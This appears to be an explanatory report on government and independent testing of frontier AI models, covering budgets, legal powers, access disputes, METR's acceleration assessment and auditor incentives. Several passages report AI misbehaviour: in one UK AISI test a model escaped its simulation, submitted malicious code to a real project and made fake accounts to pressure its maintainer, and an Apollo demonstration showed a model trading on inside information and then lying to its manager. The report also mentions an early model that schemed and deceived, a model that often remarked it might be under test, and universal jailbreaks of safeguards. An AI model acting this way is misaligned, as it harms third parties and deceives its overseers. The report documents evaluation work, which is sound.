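Congress provides the center with $10 million a year, which is the budget the Associated Press reports. Transformer's figure of about $15 million also includes a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The center receives the $10 million loan over two years, which adds $5 million a year. Because the loan is temporary, $10 million a year is the better guide to what the center can count on.

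The difference between the $10 million and $15 million figures for the center's budget also explains why two comparisons with Britain differ. The Associated Press says the center has about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as the center. Both imply a similar budget for UK AISI, about $80 million (eight times $10 million) or almost $90 million (six times $15 million).

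FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Kratsios has told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Two proposals would give it more money and a basis in law. Its duties currently come from the executive branch, so a commerce secretary can rewrite them, as Lutnick did in 2025.

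The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write the center's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule kept them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. The bill would also commission a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it new powers.

The more ambitious proposal is the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would authorise $100 million, make the center a separate part of the Commerce Department and have it license private auditors. By July the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress, mainly because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws. Its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

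Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy has supercomputers and long experience with national security work. A move to War or State would remove the commercial conflict but make foreign governments more suspicious of the center's verdicts on their companies.

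A law would make the center harder to abolish and could help it recruit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the smaller bill would let the center do something similar to what it does now, a little better. Most of the events of 2026 could still happen under that bill. Even a fixed term did not protect the BLS commissioner from being fired. To protect the center's findings, Congress would also have to require the center to publish them, with narrow exceptions for security, and limit who can see or delay them before publication.

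### Whether trust in the center has changed

No published poll appears to mention the center by any of its names, and Verasight's question about the Anthropic dispute referred only to the government as a whole. Polls on other agencies suggest that Democrats would trust the center less after 2025 and Republicans somewhat more, but few people in either party have probably heard of it. Its obscurity may have protected its public reputation while giving officials little reason to fear a backlash.

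The evidence from allies is also thin. The center and UK AISI continued to work together after the reported pause, so the British had not given up on it. No government seems to have announced that it will repeat the center's tests, as European regulators did with the FAA's work on the 737 MAX. But no government relies on the center's verdicts as Europe once relied on the FAA's, so an ally has less to withdraw.

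There is more evidence from companies, and most of it points to continued cooperation. OpenAI called for a stronger center shortly before the pause. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both the American and British institutes and called rigorous testing essential to trust in advanced AI. The July scores for Mythos Preview and the other American models came from tests with safeguards switched off, which suggests that developers were still giving the center special access after the pause.

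Cooperation is an imperfect measure of trust, because companies also had other reasons to cooperate. Their staff told Axios in May 2026 that they were working with the government partly to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). A developer might also support the center over the NSA because it is a small, voluntary body that knows the industry.

The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the center, according to Transformer. The difference could be due to the center's small budget or its confidentiality rules as much as to any doubt about its honesty. Either way, American customers could not learn from those documents what their own government's testers had found.

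## The UK AI Security Institute and other public testing bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the oldest public testing body for frontier AI, and Bloomberg has described it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model. The European Union instead gave its AI Office legal powers. A network of about ten governments is trying to make its members' tests comparable.

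### How UK AISI works

The institute grew out of a government taskforce in 2023. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave two main reasons for putting the work in government: developers test their own models to no common standard, and only governments can run tests related to national security, which require very sensitive knowledge. Checking whether a model gives correct instructions for a weapon, for example, may require classified details of how the weapon works. The second reason is stronger, since a well-run nonprofit could also apply a common standard.

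UK AISI is a group of civil servants, not a separate legal entity. Its website still lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it began, but by the autumn of 2026 the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, was issuing the government's announcements about it. The institute's directors also brief the prime minister, as in the November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Henry de Zoete previously advised Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the institute, and now helps run it under a Labour government.

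In 2025 the institute reported funding of about £66 million a year and a technical staff of more than 100. Britain's 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement gives no separate figure for the institute.

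A pre-release test begins when a developer agrees to share its model. The developer may also supply special versions of it. In a 2025 account of its work with the British testers, OpenAI said it had given them early versions of its safeguards, models trained not to refuse requests, and the internal reasoning of the system that screens conversations for biological misuse. The testers report their findings to the developer, which can fix any problems before release and alone decides whether to release the model.

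The institute publishes research papers, some results and much of its software. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free program for running evaluations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In May 2024 the institute reported on five models but identified them only by colours, so a buyer could not tell which one had answered dangerous chemistry questions. By 2026 it was naming models in some reports, though it still kept many test questions private.

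Citing the UK AI Security Institute's testing, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the latest models had exceeded that trend (Narayan (2026), *Artificial intelligence update*). At that rate, models can handle tasks about five times as long as those of a year earlier.

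### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Thian describes the change in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* as a shift from building reliable and ethical AI to fighting security threats and crime, and notes that the institute would gain a team on criminal misuse. The government also ruled out work on freedom of speech. Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, and ten days later he told Parliament that the economic benefits of AI depended on mitigating its risks (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

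Critics saw the renaming as a retreat. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the new name to the government's refusal that week to sign an international declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI at a summit in Paris, and suggested that Britain was following the United States towards innovation without regulation. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the big AI companies, used its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* to draw attention to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and warn about the risks of using frontier models in national security.

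The institute continued to research whether people can control advanced AI. Its directors told the prime minister in a November 2026 letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The AI Now Institute's concern is harder to dismiss, because the 68-country survey by Cologna and colleagues suggests that the military partnership could reduce public trust in the institute even if it improves the tests.

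Companies kept giving the institute access after the government dropped "safety" from its name. Anthropic announced a partnership with the British government at the same time as the renaming, according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Later that year, both Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute test their safeguards.

### Forty days in the autumn of 2026

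Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, on 1 September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic had let similar American organisations test the model but not UK AISI, which had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released more models, and two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked for new models to be withheld from the British.

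The evidence suggests that Anthropic was responding to a White House request, although its decision could look like retaliation because UK AISI had published an embarrassing finding about Mythos 5.1's predecessor only four weeks before the launch. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. Stan reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and also covered OpenAI. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, but it was probably new, because the institute had tested earlier models before release.

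The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The usual count of 17 days starts from the Politico article. By then Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days. On 12 October the British government said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government" (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)). That wording suggests the institute now needs goodwill from Washington as well as the companies.

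### Findings that companies acknowledged

Companies have confirmed several times that the institute found faults in their products. In 2025, OpenAI credited the institute with more than a dozen detailed reports of ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic published a similar account the same month, describing a universal jailbreak (one technique that unlocks many kinds of forbidden answer) that was serious enough for the company to redesign part of its safeguards. Developers choose what to include in such accounts and have a reason to emphasise problems they have already fixed. But they gain little by inventing weaknesses, so the accounts are good evidence that the institute's testers are skilled.

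In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were switched off and internet access was deliberately left on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the simulation and took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

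The worst run involved a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm but called it serious.

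The case reflects both well and badly on the institute. It exposed dangerous behaviour in a leading model and published a report on 4 August, and Anthropic then investigated the same runs and accepted the finding. But the testers' standard practice had given a model with strong hacking abilities a route to the internet. They have since changed that practice and improved their monitoring. A body mainly protecting its reputation would have been unlikely to publish its own mistake alongside the model's behaviour. By the Bayesian reasoning used earlier, the institute's decision to publish both should raise trust in its honesty, though the mistake lowers confidence in its care.

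### Reasons to trust the institute and reasons for doubt

The evidence for the institute's skill is strong. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with recruiting top technical staff despite paying less than private companies. Other institutes can inspect and reuse its software, so they would notice if it worked badly. Most of the models it tests are American, so Britain has less national pride at stake in their passing than the United States does. Google DeepMind, based in London, is the exception, and a severe public finding about one of its models would be better evidence of the institute's independence than another about one of Anthropic's.

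The doubts concern the institute's limited powers more than its work. It can't test an unreleased model if the company refuses, and it can't stop a release. In October 2026 Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. He had to appeal to them because neither he nor the institute could order them not to release it.

Staff also move between the institute and the companies it tests. Jade Leung, who led its technical work, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ian Hogarth, the first chair, was an investor in AI companies, and the government said he would sell his personal holdings in those that built foundation models. Such experience is hard to find elsewhere, and selling shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a tester who hopes for a job at a developer has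 a reason to avoid offending it, and the government does not appear to publish figures on how many staff leave for the companies. The institute also has a smaller financial tie to developers, as Anthropic and Amazon are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund it runs.

The institute is also close to ministers. Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, and then became its vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such a link gives the institute a way to bring technical findings to the top of government, which the US center lacked during the dispute over export controls. It also makes it harder for outsiders to distinguish the institute's conclusions from the government's.

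Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asked the institute to publish the November letter on the day he called for an international agreement on AI, and he quoted its warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The directors may well be right, and they said they remained "highly uncertain". But the letter supported a policy the prime minister already wanted, so its publication reveals little about whether the institute could publish something he disliked. There is no public evidence that a minister has changed or suppressed one of the institute's findings, but there is also no rule, such as fixed publication dates, to prevent it.

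### Its legal status

No law sets out the institute's duties or protects its director. Ministers changed its name and priorities by announcement in 2025, and a later minister could do the same. In November 2024 Kyle promised legislation to make companies' voluntary agreements binding and the institute independent of ministers, but two years later the Commons committee still listed the lack of power to obtain models as a gap in British law.

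In October 2026 Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office said the government was considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including stronger protection for hospitals and utilities and ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. None of the changes it described would let the institute demand a model.

A law that let the institute decide independently what to publish would address fears of political control, and a legal power to demand models would end its dependence on the goodwill of developers based in Britain. Neither would force an American company to hand over a model against the US government's wishes. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but because its market is much smaller than the EU's or America's, it might then get new models later than other countries do.

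### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice explaining how to comply, though Meta refused.

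The office can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for the source code or for access through the developer's interface. If it finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to restrict or withdraw the model. A company that refuses any of this faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

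| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own | EU AI Act |
| Access to models | Companies agree voluntarily | Can demand it and fine a company that refuses |
| Power over a release | None | Can request restriction or withdrawal, backed by fines |
| Approval needed before release | No | No |
| Answers to | British ministers | The European Commission |

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the EU AI Office. Members can't have ties to AI developers that would compromise their independence. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the office a formal alert. The office can then evaluate the model but doesn't have to. The panel resembles the FDA's outside advisers, whose public debate helped reassure people about the first COVID-19 vaccine, but the law does not require the AI panel to debate in public.

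The office's enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so it has little record of using them. Its technical capacity is also less established than UK AISI's, and in 2025 it invited outside contractors to bid for work on testing dangerous abilities. Its powers also do not make it politically independent. The Commission that enforces the AI Act also negotiates trade with the United States, and President Trump threatened tariffs in 2025 over other countries' digital rules. An American developer could call a fine protectionist, and a European critic could suspect that the Commission had softened one to avoid a trade war. The office still starts with an advantage abroad, since Pew found that people outside the EU trust the EU to regulate AI nearly as much as people inside it do.

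### The international network

Governments with testing institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China has never been a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name, as the British and American institutes had already done with their own.

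In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. A second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards tended to work somewhat less well outside English. People who spoke each language checked the automatic scores and did not always agree with them. Later work covered AI agents, which use tools and take several steps to complete a task.

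These exercises compare methods and don't produce joint verdicts on whether a model is safe. Certification would require more, but comparing methods is a necessary step towards it. If two laboratories can get different scores from the same downloadable model, a government has good reason to check how a test worked before accepting another country's certificate. Shared software such as Inspect removes some of the differences, but any mistake in it would affect everyone who uses it.

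### Whether one government accepts another's result

The American and British institutes' joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 come closest to a shared finding. Each institute ran its own tests of the models' hacking abilities. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they also reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. But neither institute promised to rely on the other's tests in future.

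In September 2026, neither the American nor the British government accepted the other's testing in place of its own. Washington wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before foreign partners saw the models, and the British ran their own evaluations when they regained access. Neither government rejected a finding by the other, but they disagreed about who should test first. The order matters to companies because delays cost them money. If three governments each took the 30 days that Washington asks for, one after another, a developer would wait 90 days.

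Mutual recognition between regulators can take many years to establish. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the FDA did not begin to do so until 2017, after it had assessed how individual European inspectorates worked, and it finished with the last member state in 2019. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Similarly, governments might soon accept a foreign institute's measurements of a model's hacking ability but decide for themselves how much ability is too much. Recognition can also be withdrawn within days, as it was when foreign regulators stopped relying on the FAA after the 737 MAX crashes.

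Private laboratories may offer a quicker route. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing and inspection firms, could accredit those that evaluate AI. Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognise one another's work, so a laboratory's measurements can be accepted abroad without a foreign government endorsing a British ministry's opinion. This would work only for tests with an agreed method, and few tests of dangerous AI abilities have one.

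### Proposals for an international certifier

The RAND proposal by Sargent and colleagues for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is one serious plan for an international certifier. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed another in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their international organisation would certify countries instead of models. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. Members would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, giving even reluctant governments a commercial reason to join.

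Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" for the G20 is less ambitious. It would include a principle that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham has also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's meeting in Miami. The Prime Minister's Office does not say who would appoint the experts or whether a government could refuse to let them in.

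The main objection to any international certifier is that rival states would not open their best models to it. A model's weights fit on ordinary storage devices, so an inspector who copied them would have the whole product. Testing could also reveal what a model can do for a country's military. The Americans' request in September 2026 strengthens this objection, because they hesitated to share models even with one of their closest allies. China would have at least as much reason to refuse inspectors from a body that included Americans.

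The history of nuclear inspections partly supports the objection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material, but lets the five recognised nuclear powers exclude their weapons programmes. A similar AI agency might have thorough access to countries that don't build frontier models and very little to the two that build most of them.

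Rival governments have nonetheless let each other measure sensitive things when they could limit what inspectors learned. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured the power of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites without seeing the designs of the bombs. A similar AI test could keep the model on its owner's computers while foreign inspectors supplied the questions. But the owner could then record the questions and train later models on the answers. Researchers are working on hardware and cryptography that could keep both the model and the questions secret, but no pair of rival governments has used such a system to test a frontier model.

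Trager and colleagues' plan largely avoids the problem because inspectors would examine regulators and would not need access to the models. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, already audits countries' oversight of aviation safety this way. But the plan again relies on trust in national regulators, and an audit of procedures can miss regulatory capture. The FAA was one of the most respected aviation regulators in the world when it approved the 737 MAX. A government could also protect its own AI companies by combining excellent rules with weak enforcement, which foreign auditors would struggle to prove without access to the models.

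## Nonprofit and commercial evaluators

Nonprofits and commercial firms already do much of the outside checking of frontier models. Ministers don't appoint their directors or clear their reports, which makes them attractive to people who fear politicization. However, they depend on developers, who decide what they may see and can stop inviting them.

### Who pays the nonprofits

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who later headed AI safety at the US center. It has been a separate organisation since the end of 2023. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from people who work at frontier developers. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Audacious Project, a funding scheme housed at TED. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over six months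 in 2026. Spread over five years, that would still be more than the $10 million a year that Congress gives the US center.

METR still benefits from the companies, which let it use their models for free. It also receives government money from UK AISI, one of its funders, and from the EU AI Office, which pays it for advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. Because UK AISI funds METR, a METR finding adds somewhat less to one from UK AISI than it would if the two were unconnected.

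Apollo Research, a London group that studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, started in 2023 on philanthropic grants under the legal umbrella of the charity Rethink Priorities. At the Bletchley summit it demonstrated a model that traded shares on inside information and then lied to its manager about it. Grants protect such groups from pressure by clients, but many of the donors already think advanced AI is dangerous, so sceptics may suspect that the research favours that view.

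### Access on the developer's terms

Developers have set very different terms for different tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that the company's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 without access to the model's full hidden reasoning, where a plan to deceive would be easiest to spot.

Apollo's work with Anthropic shows how much an evaluator can do without formal power. In 2025 it advised the company not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice in its documentation and changed the model before launch. In January 2026 Apollo received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release. It found no extreme misbehaviour, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often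 mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic reported this too. An evaluator that is willing to withhold its opinion is more believable when it gives one, but Anthropic still released the model on schedule.

The closest access so far dates from October 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive details. Irene Solaiman is policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and is discussing an evaluator's role with Anthropic. She commented that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

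People who work in a company's offices for months may come to see things as its staff do. The METR team is better protected against this than the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA, because METR pays the team's salaries.

Developers also risk leaks when they share confidential information with evaluators. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved discuss an unreleased model, and they use a codename. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

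### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If a company's models help to build their successors, new models may arrive faster than anyone can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

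The main measurement combined results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score rose for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

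METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, based on this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The conclusion covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. The team guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it is unclear how well the findings apply to messier work.

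In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using one of the indicators in the private report, METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", as Brinsa recounts.

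The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed that threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said that it was not relying on what it had observed from current ones. The company therefore did not accept METR's judgment about the mid-July models.

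An earlier review shows the same independence. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but only because better evidence than Anthropic's had since appeared elsewhere, including from METR's own tests. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, partly because the company had counted an employee's missing survey answer as a "no".

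### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks to further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

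Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because if fast AI progress is dangerous, publishing methods for speeding it up would make the danger worse. But a company that wanted only to protect its commercial lead would give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

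METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. It relied on records and interviews that Anthropic supplied. A developer determined to mislead METR might have succeeded, but it would have had to make its records match what 15 employees said.

METR's stated purpose is to warn the world about losing control of AI. Someone who thinks this makes it alarmist can discount its finding of rapid acceleration, but should fully accept its judgement that the July models carried little risk. Someone who thinks METR goes easy on companies to keep its access should discount the reassurance and fully accept the criticism. Mowshowitz reports that METR's researchers had not expected to find a large acceleration, which counts against the suspicion of alarmism.

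Someone outside the company and METR could check the redacted material without publishing it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A public institute with security clearances could also read both versions and state whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion, without doing new technical work.

### The auditors that six companies have promised to hire

Most companies have not opened their records to an unpaid nonprofit in this way. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign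 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. Oddly, the auditors may start before there is a standard to audit against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Anthropic is the only signatory known to have linked specific evaluators to its promise. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argues that an evaluator should hold no shares in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, easily meets that standard, but in December 2025 the two companies had announced a partnership in which Accenture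 would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude, Anthropic's model, and help clients adopt it. A firm that sells services built on a model gains if customers believe the model is safe, even if the developer's fees are a tiny part of its income.

The accord does not settle who else would qualify. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define an auditor's qualifications, independence or conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from strict rules on who can audit, but the accord does lack these definitions.

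The accord's terms also don't guarantee an auditor any particular access. The auditor's job is to assess whether the company's controls work, which might mean examining models or reading documents about them. The White House later described the arrangement more broadly as hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each auditor's access will depend on its contract.

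The auditor's reports go to the company's board committee, and the reported terms don't require anyone to publish them. A customer might learn only that an audit took place. Investors may learn more, since a listed company that hid a damaging report could break securities law.

A company that misses a date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Until then, the main consequence of missing a date is embarrassment, which deters companies only if someone publicly tracks missed dates.

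### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and since the 1970s the borrower has usually paid for the rating. That change offers some of the best evidence on how fees affect evaluators. In 1970 Moody's started charging the companies that issued bonds, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012).

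While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P on average. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that could earn it larger fees or that came from weaker borrowers. By analogy, a developer's payment would affect an audit most when the model's safety was in doubt, and would have little effect when the model was obviously safe.

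The worst failure came with mortgage securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of those that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Fees contributed, but the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. An honest AI auditor with a poor test could make an equally large mistake.

Competition did not solve the problem. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency, from the 1990s. As Fitch gained ground, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Strausz's theory of certification predicts this, because competition leaves an agency with less future income to protect.

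But when S&P entered the market for rating insurance companies, which one firm had dominated, it set higher standards for a comparable grade. Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips (2012) found that the stronger insurers in each grade chose to get S&P's rating as well, evidently to distinguish themselves from weaker ones. A strict AI auditor could find customers in the same way if buyers could tell a strict certificate from a lenient one.

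In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to have a public board, rather than the issuer, assign a rating agency to each new structured security, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. The final law required a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) never created the board. Agencies and issuers had strong reasons to oppose the reform, while the investors who would have gained were scattered and harder to organise. AI developers would have similar reasons to want to choose their own auditors.

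### How licensed verification would work

The independent verification organisation model keeps auditing private but controls who may do it. The idea owes much to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed that a government set the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of harm, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would monitor the regulators instead of the developers, and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

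The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, follows part of this plan. The US center would license and oversee the verifiers, and every frontier developer would need a licensed verifier to audit its models. Transformer notes that the draft would not force a developer to follow its auditor's recommendations. A developer could therefore release a model despite a damning report. The draft has no equivalent of the threat of closure that made Gujarat's dirtiest factories clean up.

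California's new law lets developers ignore the scheme altogether. An early draft was stricter with verifiers, allowing the attorney general to revoke an organisation's status if it lost its independence from the industry, if progress in AI made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The last condition would have given verifiers a strong reason to be careful, though a model can cause harm even after an honest and competent check.

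### The case for competing verifiers

Supporters argue that private verifiers would keep up with the technology better than a public agency. A legislature may take years to rewrite a technical rule, but a verifier can replace a test in a week. It can also charge developers enough to hire people whom a civil service salary would not attract. Hiring them is difficult for a center with $10 million a year. An unsafe model would be less likely to pass every check if several verifiers used different methods. Private verification is already developing. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC, which combines a standard security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

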